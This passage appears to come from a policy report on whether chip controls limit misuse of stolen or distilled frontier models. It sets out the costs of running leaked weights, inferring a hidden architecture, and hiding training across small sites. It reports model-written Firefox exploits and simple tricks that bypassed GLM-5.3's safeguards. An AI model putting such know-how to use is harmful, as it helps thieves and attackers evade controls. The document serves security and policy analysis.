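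| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The size gap between the 32-billion-parameter student and R1 is larger than it looks in the table, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion at a time. The student came within eight points of R1 in mathematics but fell further behind in science, which requires recalling more facts. The smallest student did well on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA.

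DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which 32 chips could do in 17 hours. The student was already a capable model that Alibaba had paid to train. Distillation uses little compute to add skills to a model that somebody else has already trained with a great deal of it.

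Epoch AI has further doubts about how far distillation can go. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use. Developers can also keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers. Finally, a model usually learns to reason well in many settings through extensive trial and error of its own, and the teacher's answers can't replace the compute this takes.

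A diplomatic dispute arose in 2026 over how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's staff to a US House committee.

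The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu AI to the list. It calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the size and sophistication of their campaigns. That doesn't follow, because a company can distill on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own work. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after the original R1, so it could at most have contributed to later versions.

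China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American companies, some of which have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The two sides were a little closer in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation and made no firm commitment, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

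The ministry is right that distillation is common, and both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. The dispute is partly over false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry hardly addresses in its reply. The value of chips as a chokepoint depends more on how much of Chinese developers' progress is due to distillation, and no published evidence settles that. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

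Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chips, since large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it supports export controls and they hold back its competitors, and the claim is only partly right. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a student the size of the hypothetical model on all of them would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, 1/500 of the compute used to train the original, and 1,000 chips could do it in three and a half days. The heavy chip use comes in the student's initial training before distillation and its trial-and-error learning afterward.

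A leak would make distillation easier. Whoever held the leaked model could run it privately as the teacher, so its developer could not block their account or make the answers less useful (which the US agencies recommend doing to suspected distillers). The holder could also see all of the teacher's output probabilities. But a student that only copies its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, and the leaked teacher would soon be out of date. To keep up, the holder would have to distill newer models through their developers' services. The developers can refuse access, although Anthropic's experience suggests this is difficult while resellers can open accounts faster than the company can close them.

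### Training spread over many sites

A large training run is easy to notice partly because its chips are usually in one place, but a developer could spread them out. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI considers it possible that runs will stop getting longer after 2027. Large companies would then have an ordinary reason to distribute training across more clusters, since that is one way to keep increasing compute. Each cluster would still be a big data center, so distributing training this way would do little to hide it.

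Someone who wanted to hide a training run would spread it across many small sites, but the size of the model makes this harder. During training, chips store several numbers for each parameter, commonly totaling 16 bytes. For the hypothetical model with 3 trillion parameters, that is 48 terabytes, which fills the memory of 600 H100s. If every site holds a whole copy of the model, 20,000 chips can be split into no more than 33 sites, each drawing about three-quarters of a megawatt, an amount an ordinary industrial building could use.

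The sites also have to keep their copies of the weights synchronized. In a normal run, the chips pool their adjustments to the weights after every batch of text, hundreds of thousands of times. Sending the invented model's weights over a one-gigabit connection takes thirteen hours, which leaves time for fewer than 160 transfers in 87 days. A connection a hundred times faster would allow about 16,000, still far too few for the normal method. Developers of decentralized training therefore have each site train separately for many batches before the sites exchange compressed changes to the weights.

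This has worked for much smaller models. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens at sites on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the hypothetical run. Covenant-72B, which its developers presented in early 2026 as the largest run of this type, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It took nearly 5 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 required.

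Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and slow connections between the sites probably increase it. A government that looks for training runs with satellite images and electricity records could miss 33 small sites. It would have a better chance of finding the run if it knew who had bought the 20,000 chips.

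## The hardware needed to run a copied model

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training its successor. A government that could trace the buyer of 20,000 chips might easily miss someone who only wants to use a leaked model. The number of chips that person needs depends on whether they want to store the file, run one copy, or run many copies that do many jobs at once.

Storing the file takes almost no hardware. The invented model is 6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, but rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks it to 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, though developers can avoid most of the loss by accounting for it during training.

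### One working copy

A drive can store the weights but is much too slow to supply them to a chip for every token, so for normal use they have to be in the high-bandwidth memory next to the processors. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which is enough to hold the weights but leaves only 36 gigabytes free, too little for the copy to be usable.

The rest of the memory is for the text the model is working on. For every token, the chips calculate numbers, called keys and values, that they need again for all later tokens. They store these in the "KV cache" so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the size of this cache for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters. A text of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes. At that rate, a long programming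 session of 128,000 tokens takes 4.5 gigabytes, and eight such sessions would fill the 36 gigabytes. The chips also need room for intermediate results and for the software that runs the model.

A real model of about the same size needs even more memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter the file would be 1.4 terabytes, but it is actually 1.56 terabytes, because some parts keep a higher precision and the format stores extra scaling numbers. At the same ratio, the invented model would take up 1.67 terabytes and would not fit on those eight chips.

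Several published reports describe what it took to run Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives figures for the newest chips, the B200 and B300. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, used H100s, and a user who posted a report on Moonshot AI's page for the model used H200s.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of Kimi K3 | Total memory |
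|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3.1 TB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |

All four set-ups are small, and each has at least 1.4 times as much memory as the file takes up. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), but that advice is for serving the model efficiently. Spheron ran the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a single server with eight B300s.

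Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour at the "spot" price, which is discounted because the company may take the chips back at short notice. Running a private copy of a near-frontier model for a day therefore costs about $1,500, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a criminal gang, let alone a state.

K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as K3. When its weights came out in November, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, pointed out that downloading them is a long way from running them, because a single machine with consumer graphics cards can't hold them. (Smaller models that do fit on such cards catch up with the frontier's earlier performance within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.)

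A large server without AI chips can run a copied model by holding the weights in ordinary memory, but it is slow. It must read 100 gigabytes of active weights for every token, so at 500 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for such a machine, it writes at most five tokens a second. A problem that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than five hours. That is too slow to run a business, but someone with a few important questions might wait, and controls on AI chips would not stop them.

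### How one server can serve many users

Generating text takes about a third of the arithmetic per token that training does, because a finished model only makes predictions and never adjusts its weights:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For the invented model, that is 2 × (2 × 10^11), or 4 × 10^11, operations. The chips also compare each token with the text before it, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

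By this rule, 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could generate more than a million Kimi K3 tokens a second. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user. The speed rose to 370 when a small model guessed several tokens ahead and the large model checked the guesses together.

The chips fall so far short because they spend most of their time waiting for data. For every token, they have to fetch about 52 gigabytes of active weights from memory and exchange results with each other, yet they use each weight for only two operations. They also can't start on the next token until they have finished the previous one.

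Batching makes use of the idle time. The server processes many users' texts together, so it fetches each weight once and applies it to every text that uses it. The saving is small at first, because different texts use different groups of weights and the chips must read more groups for each added user. Once a batch has around a hundred users, the chips are already reading nearly all the weights, so another user adds little extra reading.

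Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 show how much this helps. On a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input per user, the time to write 1,000 tokens for everyone in the batch is roughly

869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × number of users

Serving 100 users takes 0.92 seconds and serving 800 takes 1.27 seconds, so eight times the output takes only 38% more time. Beyond about 870 users, the chips have no idle time left and every new user slows down the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the chips reach that point at about 130 users. Real systems are less efficient, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a full rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second after comparing its formula with 111 test runs.

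A thief who keeps a model private can't share the cost in this way. *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a GB300 to a large owner at $2.31 an hour, or $37 an hour for sixteen. At the speeds vLLM measured, a lone user pays between $28 and $87 per million tokens. By comparison, RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens comes to $5 per million. The cost can be lower still on a busy server. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives $0.10 per million, though this probably counts input tokens, which are cheaper to process than output tokens.

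### From one user to a fleet

The number of chips a fleet needs depends on how much text it has to process, which is hard to judge from the number of users. The estimates below are for the invented model on GB200 chips. They assume each chip sustains 3 × 10^15 operations a second when serving many people, as Epoch AI's corrected figure for a full rack implies. The power column assumes each chip, including its share of the server, draws twice as much power as an H100.

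| Use | Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | The whole model has to fit in memory | 16 | 40 kilowatts |
| 1,000 agents working at once | 28 to 56 agents per 16 chips | 300–600 | 0.8–1.5 megawatts |
| A million daily users | 10 questions each a day, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out; peak three times the average | 400 | 1 megawatt |
| A million users at the same moment | The same questions, answered at 35 tokens a second | 42,000 | 107 megawatts |

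Ten million questions a day from the daily users, at 9,000 tokens each, come to 9 × 10^10 tokens. At 4 × 10^11 operations per token, that requires an average of 4.2 × 10^17 operations a second. This takes about 140 chips, and three times as many at the busiest hour.

The figure for agents is less certain. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, such as writing and testing a program, and it usually has to keep a long text in memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, includes a set-up of 16 GB200s tested with up to 56 sessions at once. At 56 sessions per group, 1,000 agents need 18 groups, or 288 chips. The invented model has almost twice as many active parameters, so it may need twice as many chips. Epoch AI's throughput figures, scaled up for the larger model, give a wider range. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 1,000 agents need about 180 chips when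 each has 25,000 tokens of input, and more than 2,000 chips when each has 128,000. But Epoch AI assumes that the chips reread the whole input for each request, and a well-run server avoids much of that by keeping the cache.

So 1,000 busy agents need about as many chips as a million people who each ask a few questions a day. Either group needs fewer than the thousands of chips that Sastry and colleagues, writing in early 2024, expected thousands of users to need, partly because newer chips do much more work.

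Older chips are a poor substitute. On 16 H200s, one user reported 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests, or less than 3 each. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts the output of a GB300 at between 43 and 169 times that of an H200, depending on how fast each user wants the answers. The true difference is probably smaller, because the H200 figure is the same at every speed, which suggests that it comes from a single set-up. Better software for running the model on older chips may also narrow the gap. Still, controls that kept only the newest chips from an actor would leave it able to run one copy but make running many copies far more expensive.

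### The world's capacity and the demand for it

Someone who can't buy chips may try to rent them, which is harder if other customers have already taken them all. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that if all of these chips ran the model Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request. The figure drops to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for a programming agent, and to 500 million with 128,000. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

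Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. The growth rate comes from the number of tokens that Google and other providers process. The level is more hypothetical. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens would be used if the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Most of them do not use nearly that much yet.

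Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that work with long texts, but its estimates leave the timing very uncertain. If the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year, the highest demand estimate had already passed the capacity for long texts by the end of 2025, while the lowest would take more than four years to reach the capacity for short texts. Providers may also switch customers to smaller models, which would let the same chips serve more requests. Still, there are some signs of strain, such as Anthropic's cuts to its users' quotas at peak hours.

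Such a shortage would barely affect someone who wants to run one copy of a stolen model. Even the 600 chips needed to run 1,000 agents are less than 0.02% of the 3.4 million, and whoever holds the model can get them by paying a little more than other customers. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so there are many owners to ask besides the leading developers and their suppliers. Cloud companies, like chip suppliers, lose little by refusing a customer during a shortage, but they need some reason for suspicion, and an order for 32 chips is ordinary.

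Large fleets are harder to rent. Serving a million simultaneous users takes 42,000 chips, more than 1% of the total, and anyone who wants that many has to compete with companies that reserve capacity years ahead. A thief who hoped to sell access to the model would suffer most, since higher rent would reduce the profit. A state with its own data centers would not need to rent, but it would have to take the chips away from other work.

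### Harms that need only a few runs

A shortage of chips offers little protection against a harm that takes only a few runs. Ord made this point about weapons, where one good answer could justify a lot of computation. In October 2026 there was measured evidence of this for computer attacks, from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

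The experiment concerned the "patch gap". Developers of open-source programs such as the web browser Firefox often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the updated program reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can learn about the flaw from the fix. Turning that knowledge into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, used to require considerable time and skill.

Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI's open-weight model, try to write exploits for Firefox. To imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, they let the model use only what was public when each Firefox version came out and gave it up to 48 hours per version. It produced a working exploit for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the fastest in 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and none of the companies hosting the model blocked the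 work. A user could have lost files and saved logins just by opening a malicious web page.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser, without success. The exploits for the most recent Firefox versions also depended on another flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder. A real attacker's first exploit would therefore probably cost much more than $1,000, and later ones would be cheap as long as the approach kept working.

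Renting the hardware to run a copied model for two days costs little. At $2.74 per chip-hour, $1,000 rents eight H100s for just under two days, and GLM-5.3 could run on those eight. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters according to *Z.ai’s open-weights GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5* (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 377 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The invented model is four times larger and would need 32 H100s, but at Hyperstack's price the full 48 hours would still cost only about $3,100.

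Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that the model can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. In an earlier Anthropic study, the company's Mythos Preview model built working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox repairs it was given. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the better attacker, because Anthropic counted success for each repair, while Ament and colleagues needed only one working exploit for each version of the browser.

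An exploit, like a trained model, is a file that can be copied. Once a model has written one, an attacker needs no AI chips to use it against any number of people who have not yet updated their software. The copying argument therefore applies more strongly to outputs like this than to the model itself.

An exploit loses its value quickly because Firefox now ships updates every week. To keep going, an attacker would need a new exploit for each update. At $1,000 a week, that is $52,000 a year, which a small criminal group could easily afford. Faster updates would help more than a higher price for compute, and Ament and colleagues recommend them, along with keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first. The experiment did not measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

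### Which uses the hardware limits

Inference hardware limits any use in which each additional result takes more computation. AI research is the clearest example, and the most important one if a stolen model could help its holder build a better one. If 1,000 agents need 300 to 600 chips, 100,000 agents need 30,000 to 60,000, which draw 75 to 150 megawatts, as much as a large data center. The experiments the agents design need additional chips. Hardware also limits anyone who wants to converse with a million people at once, whether to sell them a service or to defraud them, although a smaller model may be enough for fraud.

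However, a large-scale use does not necessarily need many chips. If a government wanted the invented model to read a billion private messages a day, each 100 tokens long, and flag the suspicious ones, the model would have to process 10^11 tokens a day. About 150 chips could do this if the work were spread evenly over the day, so a shortage of chips would not stop the government. Reading needs few chips because they can process a whole message at once instead of one token after another.

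Nor would it stop someone who needs a single exploit or one set of instructions for making a pathogen, if the model can provide it and the person can rent a few servers or wait for a slow one. Breaking into a thousand different networks at once takes an intermediate amount of hardware, because each network needs separate work. The 300 to 600 chips for 1,000 agents would cost $6 million to $12 million a year at SemiAnalysis' figure for a large owner, and more for someone renting them. A state or a very successful criminal group could pay that, but most others could not.

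## Expertise, data and integration as barriers after copying

The holder of the leaked model can run one copy on 32 rented H100s, but also needs a program that does the model's arithmetic in the right order and some way to put the answers to use. How hard this is depends on what leaked along with the weights and on what the holder wants to do.

### What the file leaves out

The table lists five things that a weights file does not contain. The times are rough guesses for a small team of good software engineers.

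| Not in the file | Can someone copy it? | Other ways to get it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Adapt free software such as vLLM | Days for a published design, months or more for a secret one |
| Training recipe and data | In part | Hire people who know the recipe, collect data, run experiments | None to run the model, months to years to build a successor |
| Tools around the model (web search, agent software) | Yes | Use free versions or write new ones | Days to weeks |
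| Staff who keep it working | No | Hire or train them | Weeks to months |
| An organization that uses the output | No | Adapt an existing one | Weeks for a narrow task, years for a large company |

The training recipe matters only to someone who wants to build a successor. A thief might copy the developer's written instructions along with the weights, but such instructions are seldom complete. Hughes (2026) writes in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that people who try to reproduce a published result typically have to work out by experiment the details that the original paper left out.

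Much of the text that developers train on comes from the public internet, where anyone can collect it again. Answers that a developer paid experts to write are harder to replace. But most holders of a copied model have a more immediate need for data of their own to run it on. A government that wants a model to read a billion private messages a day must first intercept them, and having the model's weights doesn't help with that.

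### A documented model and a bare file

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens and back. Other people then write software and guides, as the makers of vLLM did for Kimi K3. An engineer used to managing servers can probably follow such a guide in a few days.

A bare file from an unreleased model is much harder to use. No one seems to have measured how much harder, but the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* contains some informed guesses. The file shows at least how many blocks of numbers the model has and how big they are, and it often includes a helpful name for each block. For example, a block with 160,000 rows and 8,000 columns is probably the table that turns each of 160,000 possible tokens into 8,000 numbers. Ninety blocks of identical shape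 suggest ninety layers.

The sizes of the blocks do not show everything that happens between them. Each layer applies a simple formula, the activation function, to its results, and the file may not record which one. If the model uses one standard function throughout, an engineer can try the common ones and keep whichever scores best on a test. With more unknown choices, trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten choices with four options each make about a million combinations. The engineer can skip most of these if each correct choice noticeably improves the model.

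One participant guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contains, which is too wide a range to plan with. The same participant said getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

Two people in the discussion pointed out that a thief who can get at terabytes of closely guarded weights can very likely take some of the code too. Not knowing the model's architecture is therefore a real obstacle only if the developer stores the code separately and guards it equally well.

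### How much of the skill is tacit

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory. Communal knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know a part.

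Running a model takes some weak tacit knowledge, such as which settings cause a crash when the text gets long, but no muscle memory. Engineers post a lot of this knowledge online. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge even in biology. This erosion should be stronger in computing, because a working program records much of its author's skill and anyone can copy the program.

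Fine-tuning takes a little more judgment, mainly about which examples to use. Training a frontier model takes far more, and much of it is spread across a team. When the error jumps during a run on tens of thousands of chips, the staff have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier version or look for a broken machine. Researchers who change employers take some of this knowledge with them, but a leaked file contains none of it. So a lack of expertise should delay someone who wants to build the next model much longer than someone who wants to use the copied one.

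### From a working model to a finished product

Even people with full access to a leading model, its tools and its documentation often get less out of it than its abilities suggest. The best evidence comes from software, where AI is most advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

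| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch had not.

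They explain the pattern by "weak links". AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when to release it. The study puts the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. As an illustration, suppose that code and human work count equally at one stage and both start at 1. The standard formula is then

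output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would still never exceed 1.26.

The study is not a randomized experiment, leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and measures quality only indirectly. It may also understate what people can do with the models of late 2026, since its data end earlier in the year. But its subjects were working programmers with paid, supported tools, and an organization that stole the same model would have the same weak links without the support.

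In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people have to find uses for a new method, adopt them and then reorganize their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had rearranged whole plants around them, which took decades.

Even if AI spreads slowly through an economy, a copied model may need only one competent user to do damage. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and train its staff before it relies on a model, but a criminal who wants malware needs no approval and doesn't much care if the program is badly written, as long as it works. This objection seems right for narrow attacks, but the argument about slow diffusion still holds for a company or state that hopes to get rich from a stolen model.

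Narrow attacks need some integration too. In the Firefox experiment, the preparation cost far more than the successful runs, and a group without the skills to do it would have to hire someone. But once anyone shares the finished set-up, other attackers can copy it as easily as the model.

### Laboratory work as the hard case

Biology is different because a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill comes from working with a mentor and cannot be learned from reading. Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio think this fails to separate easy skills from difficult ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to carry out a full procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They worry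 that the easiest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that it was unclear whether this would help a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in the largest trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the usual safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

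Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterward and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

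The trial cannot rule out a useful amount of help from the AI models. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results are still evidence against a very large effect from those models. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find.

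Models of the same generation helped far more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may be much more useful for digital analysis than for physical work.

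*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and traced much of the failure to poor choices of materials and methods, rather than to a lack of manual skill. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make these choices before they started. The original analysis counted 56 people who requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

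That is about twice the success rate implied by the original count, though the people who found the right plan may have been more able to begin with. Manual skill also mattered, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect new trials to find more benefit.

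There are signs that AI is lowering the expertise barrier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant benefit from AI, and a later one in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

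Evidence on the newest models is thinner. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small comparison between two models can't establish that, since both might help equally. The company's laboratory trials with more capable models were still at an early stage in November 2026.

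### Whether agents can supply the missing expertise

If AI agents can do the work of skilled people, most of the obstacles that remain after a model is copied may soon disappear. A leaked model cannot help with installation until it is running, but its holder can use another model to install it. Installing a model is ordinary work, so the other model's provider would have little reason to refuse.

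This objection is strong for code. In *MirrorCode*, a test published by Epoch AI, O'Connell (2026) found that AI can rewrite whole programs without seeing the original source code. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the central code from 48 published computer science projects and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). Working out an unknown architecture is a similar problem, because the agent can check each guess by whether the model's predictions improve. Agents can probably replace the code more easily than anything else missing from a bare file.

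Agents are less reliable at recreating a training recipe. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build specialized AI tools for biology from training data and incomplete descriptions, with limited computing power. The agents reproduced some tools well, though they may partly have remembered published versions, and did poorly on a highly complex one. A thief without the training data would have a harder task. But the skill is spreading to small models. Hughes trained a 27-billion-parameter model that used coding agents as tools and reproduced research better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

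Expert judgment in the laboratory is harder still. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, so this weakness may not last long. Similarly, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

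Machines are also taking over some of the manual work. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes a laboratory at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks where AI-run robots replace the benches. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that such laboratories can run day and night, but that people still have to repair them. A customer of a robotic laboratory might need no manual skill, but would need the laboratory's owner to accept the order, and the owner can ask what the experiment is for.

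## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

AI agents are reducing the skill needed to use a copied model. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance is also falling, so a group that can't afford the chips today may be able to in a few years. The invented model's final training run costs at least $114 million. Someone who waits could train an equally good model for much less, without a leaked copy, but researchers disagree widely about how long they would have to wait.

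### Three costs of the same performance

A fixed capability is a set level of performance, such as answering 75% of the questions on a particular science test correctly. METR (2026) defines its cost as the lowest price at which a system can reach that score. A system that can't reach the score at any price has no such cost.

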